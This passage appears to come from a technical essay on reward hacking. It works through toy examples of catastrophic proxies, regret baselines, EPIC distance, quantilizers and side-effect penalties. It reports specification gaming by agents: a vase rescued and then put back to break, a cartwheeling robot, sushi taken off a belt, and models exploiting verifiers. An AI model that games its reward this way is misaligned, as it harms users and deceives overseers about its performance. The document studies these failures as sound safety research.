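- As $k$ grows, the average proxy reward never falls.
- As $k$ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to states with nearly the highest proxy reward.
- The average proxy reward approaches its highest possible value. For bounded rewards, this follows from the condition before it.

One such optimizer multiplies each state's probability by $e^{k\tilde{R}}$ and rescales. This is the simple model of training used earlier, with $k$ in place of $t$. Another optimizer goes directly to a single best state.

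A proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic if the true reward ends up at or below $\eta$ for every starting distribution and every optimizer:

$$\limsup_{k \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(\tilde{R}, p)}[R] \le \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a level of true reward, at least the lowest possible and less than the highest. Choosing $\eta$ also sets an amount of regret, the highest possible true reward minus $\eta$. This is the minimum regret, since the true reward may end up anywhere below $\eta$, although Cross and colleagues call it the maximum. "Catastrophic" without an $\eta$ means that the true reward ends at its lowest possible value.

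The word "catastrophic" is misleading when $\eta$ is high. The proxy in the four-answer example is 6-catastrophic because every optimizer ends at D. That includes the optimizer that starts from W, which raises the true return from 2.4 to 6.

Their first theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 (the worst imaginable outcome) and 1 (the best). A proxy passes their test if it differs from the true reward in at most a share $\beta$ of the states. If no state is worth 1 and the states aren't all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever $\beta$ is large enough to allow disagreement about one state. To prove this, they take the true reward and change the value of the worst state to 1.

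In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. It is best if both trains go straight. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | True reward | Catastrophic proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

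The proxy is exactly right about three of the four states, but optimizing it causes the crash, with a normalized regret of 1. More switches make the test harder to get right. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so a test that allowed errors in one state per million would still accept a catastrophic proxy.

The railway proxy also shows how much the correlation between the two rewards can depend on the reference policy. If the reference chooses all four settings equally often, the correlation is slightly negative, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition wouldn't count the second column of rewards as a proxy. If the reference varies its settings but never causes a crash, the correlation is 1.

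The theorem depends on every state being worth less than 1, the maximum reward. If some states are worth exactly 1, and the true reward takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of these perfect states and one other state. If it were right about a perfect state, that state would share the highest proxy reward, and some optimizer would end there. For example, if answer C's 10 points are the highest possible score, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about two answers. If 11 points were possible, being wrong about one would be enough.

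Cross and colleagues also show that in a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy always exists even if the test ignores only small differences and limits large ones to a tiny region, because one can add a thin spike to the proxy at the worst state. In another model, the proxy rises with everything people care about but weighs those things differently than people do. Optimizing it leads to an outcome where none of those things can improve without another getting worse, but that outcome may still be bad. An $\eta$-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when at least one such outcome is worth $\eta$ or less. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

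All three results are about which proxies could pass a test, not which ones training would produce. Cross and colleagues say this too, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be good ones. The spike is not a natural mistake, which could make the whole theory look unrealistic. The restaurant example seems more realistic to me, since people often agree on what matters but disagree on the trade-offs.

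### For and against the optimum as a baseline

The main argument for regret is that a weak comparison can't make the result look better than it is. Developers often report the percentage of comparisons in which a new model's answers beat the old model's. By the true reward, "always D" beats W in 90 percent of comparisons but still scores 4 points below the best possible policy.

Win rates are even less informative when the proxy determines the winner. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) gives the example of best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The kept answer beats a single answer from the same model in $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons under the proxy, but regret can keep growing with $n$. With 100 draws from S, the kept answer wins or ties more than 99 percent of the time under the proxy, but its average true reward is about 6.0, compared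 with 8.7 for S without selection.

The main argument against regret is that it doesn't distinguish mediocre results from harmful ones. Marklund and colleagues make this objection to much of the theoretical work on misalignment, including the papers by Everitt and Brown. A policy can be much worse than the best one and still be useful. "Always D" has a regret of 4 whether or not its users would have been better off without it.

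Regret can also change while the policy stays the same. If somebody discovers an answer worth 100, the normalized regret of "always D" rises from 0.4 to 0.94, even though users get the same answers as before. The higher regret is a reason to look for the better answer, but it would be strange to conclude from it that the old training run was reward hacking.

Regret is also hard to calculate in practice, because nobody knows the best possible return for most tasks, but it can be bounded. Any policy with a higher true return gives a lower bound, so if a human expert's answers average 9, "always D" has a regret of at least 3. If the scale ends at 10, its regret is at most 4. The best possible return is known for maths or programming tasks that all have a correct solution, if the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It is then 1, and regret is the share of answers that are wrong.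 Finding that share still requires more than the verifier's output, since the model may be exploiting the verifier.

### Which optimum?

The best possible policy also depends on what information a policy is allowed to use. Everitt and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that knows the true reward, which the agent may have no way of learning. Suppose that the true rewards in the four-answer example are equally likely to be the original ones or their mirror image (10, 6, 0 and 4). Every answer is then worth 5 on average. Every policy therefore has an expected regret of 5 compared with an informed policy, which always earns 10, but zero compared with the best policy that lacks this information. The regret of 5 comes from not knowing the true reward, so the agent could not reduce it by optimizing more or less.

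A model's abilities can also limit the optimum. If a small model can't produce answer C more than 30 percent of the time, its best policy gives C that often and D otherwise, for a true return of 7.2. Compared with that policy, "always D" has a regret of only 1.2. This is the fairer number for judging the proxy, because even a perfect reward function wouldn't have raised the small model's return above 7.2. The full regret of 4 points matters to someone deciding whether to use a larger model.

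*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) makes the choice explicit by measuring regret against a comparator policy that the analyst picks. It studies methods that improve a model's answers by selecting among samples, without further training. The smallest regret such a method can guarantee depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which is roughly how likely the starting model is to produce the comparator's answers. "Always C" is a reasonable comparator for S, which answers C 80 percent of the time, but a much more demanding one for W, which answers C 5 percent of the time.

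In experiments, researchers usually replace the optimal policy with one trained on the true reward, or sometimes with the best checkpoint of the same run. Neither is necessarily the best policy available. Regret measured against a policy trained on the true reward can even be negative, as it would be for the policy trained with an occupancy penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato-watering gridworld.

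Some papers on learning from preferences don't measure regret against an optimal policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does, but notes that much recent work instead uses the policy that generated the behaviour. Regret in that sense is a comparison with a reference policy, so a weak reference can make the result look better than it is, as in any such comparison.

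## Averaging over a distribution of policies

One reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest a weaker, probabilistic version that looks at how many policies the proxy misorders. They note that this seems to require an assumption about how likely optimization is to encounter each policy, and they don't give a formula. The simplest one takes a probability distribution $\nu$ over policies, draws two policies from it independently, and asks how often they form a reversed pair:

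$$M_\nu = \Pr_{\pi, \pi' \sim \nu}\left[\, J(\pi, \tilde{R}) > J(\pi', \tilde{R}) \text{ and } J(\pi, R) < J(\pi', R), \text{ or vice versa} \,\right].$$

If $\nu$ gives every policy in a finite set positive probability, the misordering probability $M_\nu$ is zero exactly when the two rewards are unhackable on that set. Otherwise, $M_\nu$ measures how often the rewards misorder pairs of policies drawn from $\nu$, whereas the strict definition only classifies the rewards as hackable.

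### One proxy, several error rates

In the four-answer example, each of the simplest policies always gives the same answer. The proxy misorders only one pair of them, "always C" and "always D". How much this matters depends on how often the distribution produces that pair.

| How the two answers are drawn | Misordering probability |
| --- | --- |
| All six pairs of different answers equally likely | 1/6, or 16.7% |
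| Independently from the weak model W | 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5% |
| Independently from the strong model S | 2 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 8% |

The rewards are the same in every row, but the rate is sixteen times higher under S than under W. The rates for W and S include pairs of identical answers, which can't be misordered. Two draws from S match 65.5 percent of the time, so even the true reward with its sign flipped would misorder only 34.5 percent of pairs.

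How often the two rewards disagree changes again when policies are randomized. If we draw two policies at random from a small ball of answer probabilities around W, the rewards disagree about which is better when moving from one policy to the other raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Every direction of change is equally likely, so the chance of disagreement is the angle between the two reward vectors, after subtracting each one's average over the four answers, divided by 180 degrees. That angle is about 44.5 degrees, which gives a chance of about 25 percent. The chance is the same around S because the angle depends only on the rewards.

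Developers already use measures of this kind. The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled examples in which it scores the preferred answer above the alternatives. With one alternative per example and no ties, this is 1 minus the misordering rate on the test set. Kendall's tau, another common measure, is 1 minus twice the misordering rate when there are no ties, or 0.67 for the four answers. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which builds a reward model on vision models, reports tau separately for expert behaviour and random behaviour. The model ranked states from random behaviour much less accurately, although its training data included both kinds. Reinforcement learning from scratch begins with random behaviour, so good accuracy on expert data would help little at that stage.

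### Errors with different consequences

A misordering rate counts all reversals equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) object to this feature of ranking accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* and show that an error's effect depends on the starting model and the learning algorithm. They study policy gradient, the standard family of training methods for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients.

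If the proxy is wrong only about answers that the starting model rarely gives, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a while. This guarantee weakens quickly because the maximum starting probability it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the errors have size 1, the answers' feature vectors have length 1, and the two trained policies may differ by at most 0.1 in total variation distance. The guarantee then requires a starting probability below about nine in a million for training up to time 1, and below four in ten billion for training up to time 2.

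Other errors can help training. If the answers don't share features, policy gradient changes an answer's logit, the score that determines its probability, at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage over the average reward. If W trains on the true reward, B's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.40 × 1.6 = 0.64 and C's at 0.05 × 7.6 = 0.38. B is mediocre and C is the best answer, but B's logit rises faster because W gives B more often. If the proxy wrongly gave B a reward of −1 but was otherwise correct, B's logit would fall and C's would rise at 0.48. This error reverses A and B, giving a misordering probability of 40 percent under W, but it steers training towards C.

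Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that account for such effects. These usually correlated better with a language model's performance after RLHF than ordinary ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### EPIC and its coverage distribution

One can also average over situations instead of pairs of policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that does this, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They wanted to evaluate a learned reward without training a policy on it, partly because a trained policy reveals only some of the reward's mistakes. For example, a user might prefer state A, then B, then C, while the learned reward ranks C above B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable after deployment, it goes to C, the user's least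 favourite.

EPIC first removes potential shaping. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a step out of state $s$ when the action and the next state are independent random draws from chosen distributions, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over states. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the adjusted reward is

$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\big(m(s') - \bar{m}\big).$$

If shaping raises the potential of $s$, both $R(s,a,s')$ and $m(s)$ fall by the same amount, so the change cancels. A change in the potential of $s'$ cancels in a similar way. EPIC then computes the correlation $r$ between the two adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which gives a probability to each possible step. The distance is

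$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-r)/2}.$$

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for a flipped sign.

For single-answer tasks, the adjustment subtracts each prompt's average reward. The same subtraction corrects for pooling prompts in Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation. In the four-answer example, the EPIC distance between proxy and true reward is 0.23 with W as the coverage distribution, 0.39 with S, and 0.38 if all four answers are equally likely. The STARC distance is also 0.38, because the two calculations are the same in this last case.

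Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits the regret from optimizing the proxy. If $\pi^*$ is optimal for the true reward and $\tilde{\pi}^*$ for the proxy, then with returns as plain discounted sums,

$$J(\pi^*, R) - J(\tilde{\pi}^*, R) \le \frac{16\, K\, \lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \tilde{R}).$$

The constant $K$ measures coverage. At every time, the probability that either optimal policy takes a given step must be at most $K$ times that step's probability under $\mathcal{D}$. W and S each give D only 5 percent of the time, so $K$ is 20 for both. This makes the bounds on regret run into the hundreds, although no policy in the example can have a regret above 10.

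Uniform coverage guarantees that $K$ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. This limit is ten million for a small problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions. If an action is a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ actions. The bound under uniform coverage is therefore valid but useless for language models. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also criticize the bound because it applies only to optimal policies, and they show that EPIC doesn't bound worst-case regret as they define it.

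EPIC did better in experiments than its bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, using steps taken by a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of the two. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the goal.

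| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
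| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance ranked the learned rewards the same way under all three distributions, and it predicted which would train good policies. It failed badly for Mirage under two of them. Under random coverage, Mirage had a smaller distance to the true reward than any learned reward did, and under expert coverage it was indistinguishable from the true reward, yet training on Mirage gave the worst result in the table. The mixture revealed the problem because the expert part often took the agent around the wall and the random part made it stray from the goal.

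The reward learned from demonstrations failed in a similar way. The method that produced it trains a policy alongside the reward, and that policy had a true return of −5.43. A policy trained from scratch on the finished reward got −27.3. Gleave and colleagues infer that the reward was reasonable for the steps the original policy took but not for those taken by a policy learning from scratch.

### Optimization makes rare behaviour common

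Mirage illustrates the main difficulty with any such average. Optimization moves probability towards behaviour with a high proxy reward, including behaviour that was rare under the distribution. If the mean squared error of a reward model is $\varepsilon^2$, the squared error on an answer with probability $p$ can be as large as $\varepsilon^2/p$. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 allows an error of 10 points on a one-in-a-million answer.

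Suppose W also gives a fifth answer, E, one time in a million, with a true reward of −1,000 and a proxy reward of 9. The proxy misorders E with every other answer, but this raises the misordering probability by only 0.0002 percentage points. The EPIC distance under W rises from 0.23 to 0.28. Fully optimizing the proxy now leads to the policy "always E", which has a true return of −1,000. The regret bound reflects this danger, since $K$ rises from 20 to a million, but it was already too loose to be useful.

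A low misordering probability can also come from a narrow distribution. A model that answers C 99.9 percent of the time and D otherwise has a misordering probability of 0.2 percent, which is lower than W's. But full optimization lowers this model's true return by 4 points, while it raises W's by 3.6.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that better selection can't remove the problem entirely. It defines the coverage $C$ of a comparator policy as the average, over the comparator's answers, of the comparator's probability divided by the starting model's. For "always C" this is 1/0.05 = 20 under W and 1.25 under S. When coverage is at least 16, no method that samples from the starting model and scores the samples can guarantee a regret below $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \varepsilon^2}$. The proxy's mean squared error under W is 1.85, so the lower bound there is about 1.5 points. If the comparator's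 answers were a hundred times rarer under the starting model and the mean squared error stayed the same, the bound would be ten times higher.

Cross and colleagues' disagreement-rate theorem concerns the same weakness, for a uniform distribution over states of the world. They suggest limiting optimization with designs such as quantilizers.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer samples at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. Taylor's quantilizer fixes the fraction of behaviour to keep, whereas Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent sets a threshold on the observed reward.

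Let $p(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ under the base distribution. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the answers by proxy reward, from highest to lowest, and sets a cut-off where their cumulative probability reaches $q$. Each answer above the cut-off gets probability $p(a)/q$, the answer at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and the rest get zero.

No answer becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For answers above the cut-off, this follows from the construction. If $P$ is the total base probability above the cut-off, the answer at the cut-off gets $1 - P/q = (q-P)/q$. Its own base probability is at least $q - P$, since otherwise the list would have continued, so it gets at most $p(a)/q$ too. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost, known or unknown. With $Q$ for the quantilizer's probabilities,

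$$\sum_a Q(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\, c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p(a)\, c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. MIRI reports that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that meet this bound.

Applied to W and S, the method gives these true returns:

| Fraction $q$ | Base distribution W | Base distribution S |
| --- | --- | --- |
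| 1 (imitation) | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 (always D) | 6 | 6 |

With $q = 0.1$, both quantilizers answer C half the time and D half the time. With $q = 0.5$, the one built on W still answers B 80 percent of the time, while the one built on S answers C 90 percent of the time. The best fraction is 0.1 for W but 0.85 for S, where the return is about 9.8. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't find these values directly.

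The cap on probabilities makes an average over the base distribution useful again. In the example with answer E, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ gives E only once in 100,000 draws and has a true return of 7.99. But the cap doesn't keep the misordering rate low. Two draws from this quantilizer misorder about 50 percent of the time, a hundred times the rate for W, because the quantilizer can make an answer ten times more likely in each draw.

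Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since an answer's chance of appearing among $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its probability in a single draw. The cap rises with $n$, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that the method's performance eventually degrades as $n$ grows.

The cost bound is useful only if the base distribution has a low expected cost. If D had a hidden cost of 100 and the other answers had none, W would have an expected cost of 5 and its quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would have an expected cost of 50, exactly the permitted tenfold increase. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the caps multiply if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With $q = 0.5$ for each of 100 tokens, a particular text can become $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times more likely.

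Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a guarantee on true return also requires a limit on how far the proxy underestimates the true reward, though the proxy may overestimate it. Without such a limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. A large limit makes the guarantee weak. In the example, the proxy underestimates C by 5 points, so Carey's bound for W with $q = 0.1$ is −38.5, far below the actual return of 8.

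Carey also tested quantilizers that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simple control tasks and games. In all three, they had higher true returns than agents trained fully on the proxy. They did substantially better than plain imitation in one task, and only with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This is decent evidence for limiting optimization, but weaker evidence that quantilizing improves on plain imitation.

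### The policies that training produces

The distribution of policies that a given training process produces would best answer Skalse and colleagues' question. The simple model of training used earlier, in which an answer's probability grows in proportion to $e^{t\tilde{R}}$, lets us calculate such a distribution. Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints from each run.

| Training time $t$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
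| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True return, starting from W | 2.40 | 5.26 | 6.06 | 6.03 | 6.01 |
| True return, starting from S | 8.70 | 8.91 | 7.74 | 6.60 | 6.15 |

The proxy return rises throughout both runs, so a pair of checkpoints is misordered whenever the later one has a lower true return. This is true of 3 of 10 pairs from W and 9 of 10 from S. These rates are far above the 0.5 percent and 8 percent from drawing single answers, and they fit the outcomes of the two runs better.

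The count still ignores how much true return is lost in each reversal. If the run from W continued, with checkpoints at the same interval, nearly all pairs would eventually be misordered, even though the true return would never fall as much as 0.1 below its peak. Averaging the loss over all pairs, with correctly ordered pairs counted as zero, separates the runs more sensibly. For the five checkpoints, the average loss is 0.01 points from W and 1.5 from S.

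This distribution is hard to specify before training because it depends on the proxy, the starting model, the algorithm and the stopping time. Training can also find behaviour that nobody expected. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel under better optimization. The cartwheeling scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator. A distribution based on those policies would have given cartwheeling almost no weight.

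Waiting until training ends avoids the forecasting problem, but by then there is little reason for a forecast because the developer can evaluate a sample of the final policy's behaviour directly. Earlier runs with similar models can provide a rough distribution in advance. This is probably the most practical choice, but it works only if the new run doesn't produce behaviour that was absent from the earlier ones.

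## Comparing with no agent and with an unrelated goal

All the baselines so far are returns of policies, so they take for granted that somebody deploys an agent. To find out whether an agent does harm, one has to compare it with a world in which nobody deployed it. Marklund and colleagues do this with the no-agent value. They give the environment a separate set of transition probabilities for when the agent is absent. Let $S_0$ be the state of the world when the agent becomes available, and $S_1, S_2, \dots$ the states that follow without it. The no-agent value is

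$$V_\emptyset = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(S_{t+1})\right].$$

The reward here depends only on the state, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards. Performance is detrimental if it falls below $V_\emptyset$, the value with no agent. This value can be hard to determine because the world keeps changing without the agent, as people work and things wear out.

### What counts as doing nothing

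Researchers who study side effects had already met this problem. A side effect is damage that an agent does on the way to its goal because the reward function leaves it out, such as breaking a vase that stands in the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage such damage by giving the agent the reward

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

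where $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried three baseline states in small gridworlds.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person, while the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent receives a penalty for a change it didn't cause. With two of the three measures of departure from the baseline, agents learned to take the sushi off the belt. Agents without any penalty mostly left it alone.

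The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Under several of the penalties, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break.

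The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its most recent step. It penalizes each action only once, which removes the incentive to undo the action's effects later. However, comparing only the current state with this baseline leaves delayed damage unpenalized. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks immediately, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the futures that would follow from the current state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more.

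These penalties measure how much an agent changes, regardless of whether the change is good. The same baselines can serve as thresholds for value. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0. An agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back ends at 0, the same as with no agent, so it did no harm by the no-agent threshold. By the stepwise baseline, putting the vase back lowered the value by 1. I think both assessments are right. The no-agent value matters when deciding whether to deploy the agent, and the stepwise baseline matters when deciding whether to leave it running for another step.

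"Doing nothing" can also mean two things. Krakovna and colleagues use a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, but they mention an alternative in which nobody ever turns the agent on. The two differ greatly for an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison. If nobody had turned the agent on, a person would be driving or the car would be in the garage. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but they admit such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

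### Delegating and acting at random

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a baseline in 2021 that avoids the crash. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, the agent can hand control to a person at any step, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does. For the car, the baseline is a person driving the whole way. An agent can always match this baseline by delegating. The quantilizer's cost bound also becomes a comparison with delegating if the base distribution is the person's own behaviour. But the standard is weak for tasks that people do badly. If a person would fail to land a rocket nine times in ten, an agent that fails eight times in ten meets the standard.

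A policy that acts at random is easier to run than a world without the agent, but it is an unreliable substitute because its effect depends on what the actions can do. A random agent in the building game Minecraft would change almost nothing, so its value would be slightly below the no-agent value, but an insulin pump that gave random doses could kill the patient. Marklund and colleagues reject the random-action value for this reason.

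### Losing ground from the starting state

The starting state is a sound baseline if nothing changes without the agent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such a world, where only a robot can change anything. People value $L$ attributes of this world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of these attributes.

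One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. When the proxy was revenue plus engagement quality, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level. It also ended below that level when the proxy was any other pair of attributes.

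This happens because the robot can lower any attribute outside the proxy that is still above its minimum and spend the resources on an attribute in the proxy. So if the process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that utility ends below any given level under two conditions. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable, and at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

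In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects to the second condition. In his example, utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither $x$ nor $y$ can be negative, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimizing the proxy leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$.

| Starting state | Utility at the start | Utility after optimizing | Loss compared with the start | Loss compared with the best state |
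| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x = 3$, $y = 3$ | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| $x = 2$, $y = 2$ | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.4 |

The first condition holds in both rows, but only the first row shows a loss from the starting state. Beauty can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. The starting state matters here in the same way that the choice between W and S matters in the four-answer example.

Neth proposes a condition on the starting state instead. Some attribute outside the proxy must be above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the start. Fully optimizing the proxy then leads to a state worse than the start. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, although checking the condition requires some idea of how much the unmeasured attribute matters.

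Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how hard it can be to guarantee any gain over no agent. If the robot might destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the designer gets the best worst-case outcome by switching it off immediately, for a gain of exactly zero. If the robot can leave all unmentioned attributes unchanged, then with a suitable proxy, every increase in the proxy also increases true utility. Research on side effects aims to keep those attributes unchanged, but this is difficult when nobody has a list of them.

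### A scale for catastrophe

A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the no-agent value, but that is not a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore want a second, much lower reference value to set a scale for how bad an outcome is. They are worried about agents that pursue something else and do damage as a by-product, so they don't use the worst possible value, which corresponds to an agent that deliberately works against people.

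Their choice is the orthogonal value. The no-agent world carries information about what people want, because people have improved it and continue to do so, and because they evolved to like some of its features, such as oxygen. The orthogonal value is the true return of a sequence of states that carries no such information. Formally, the sequence is statistically independent of the true reward, and its distribution is the simplest possible, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can calculate. With $V_\perp$ for this value, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

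$$V \le \eta V_\perp + (1-\eta) V_\emptyset,$$

for $\eta$ between 0 and 1. So $\eta$ is a share of the drop from the no-agent value to the orthogonal value, whereas Cross and colleagues' $\eta$ is a level of true reward.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the no-agent value and the orthogonal value for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The reward is highest at one randomly placed cell and lowest at another. People have already moved the world's state fairly close to the good cell. Without an agent, they move it one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step and otherwise leave it in place. With a discount factor of 0.9, the no-agent value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the quality of the starting state and 3.7 from later progress. The orthogonal value is 0 because each cell's reward averages to zero over the possible locations of the good and bad cells.

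| Outcome | Value | Share of the drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent | 7.8 | 0 |
| World stays in its starting state | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| Threshold for $\eta = 0.5$ | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Orthogonal value | 0 | 1 |

If an agent froze the world in its starting state, it would destroy nothing, but people would lose almost half of what they would otherwise have had. A starting-state baseline would not count this loss at all. The grid also shows why random actions are a poor substitute for having no agent. A deployed agent takes over all movement, so one that moved at random would end up somewhat below 4.1, not near 7.8.

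The formula doesn't involve a proxy. Suppose users in the four-answer example would get 7 without a model, and a string of random characters is worth 0. "Always D" then covers 14 percent of the drop from 7 to 0, and the untrained weak model W covers 66 percent. W does more harm, although nobody optimized a proxy to produce it. The formula measures only how bad an outcome is, so a definition of reward hacking would still need a condition on the proxy.

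### Twelve symbols in Minecraft

Most people can't tell how bad it is to lose 7.8 points on a grid, so Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft to argue that the drop deserves the name. In their example, a player spends a long time building a city, and the designer may then deploy an agent to help. The world has a billion cells, each with one of 440 types of block. The designer loves some cities and hates others, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider.

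A Python program for the uniform distribution over all these worlds needs 12 symbols, not counting the lines that every such program shares. A uniform draw gives a heap of random blocks. Another very short program always gives a world full of air. Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that any program of at most 12 symbols could favour worlds with good cities or spider cities, because it would have to describe something about them. The simplest distribution therefore loses everything the player built but stays far above the worst case.

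I find this argument convincing for Minecraft, though it is informal. The paper also proves that a simple distribution can't give much probability to a particular complex state. That bound contains a constant that depends on the programming language, and the constant could make the bound useless for programs as short as 12 symbols.

In the real world, the argument has the awkward consequence that a terrible accident might be only a tiny share of the full drop, because a random arrangement of the Earth's matter has no cities, people or breathable air. The size of the share also depends on what the states describe. A fatal insulin overdose is close to the full drop if the states describe one patient and close to zero if they describe the planet.

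### Uninformed policies and uninformed rewards

An earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), considers an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy based only on outcomes. It compares this agent with two reference values, each based on a different kind of ignorance.

An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The best one sets the "contemporary value",

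$$V_0 = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(O_\pi)],$$

where $O_\pi$ is the outcome of policy $\pi$ and the average covers everything the designer is unsure of. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network is a typical case. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

An uninformed reward function contains no such information either, but the agent that maximizes it knows the environment fully. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary pattern. The "primordial value", $\bar V$, is the true value obtained by maximizing the best uninformed reward function. The paper counts performance as catastrophic if it is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which the analyst sets somewhere between $V_0$ and a level slightly above $\bar V$.

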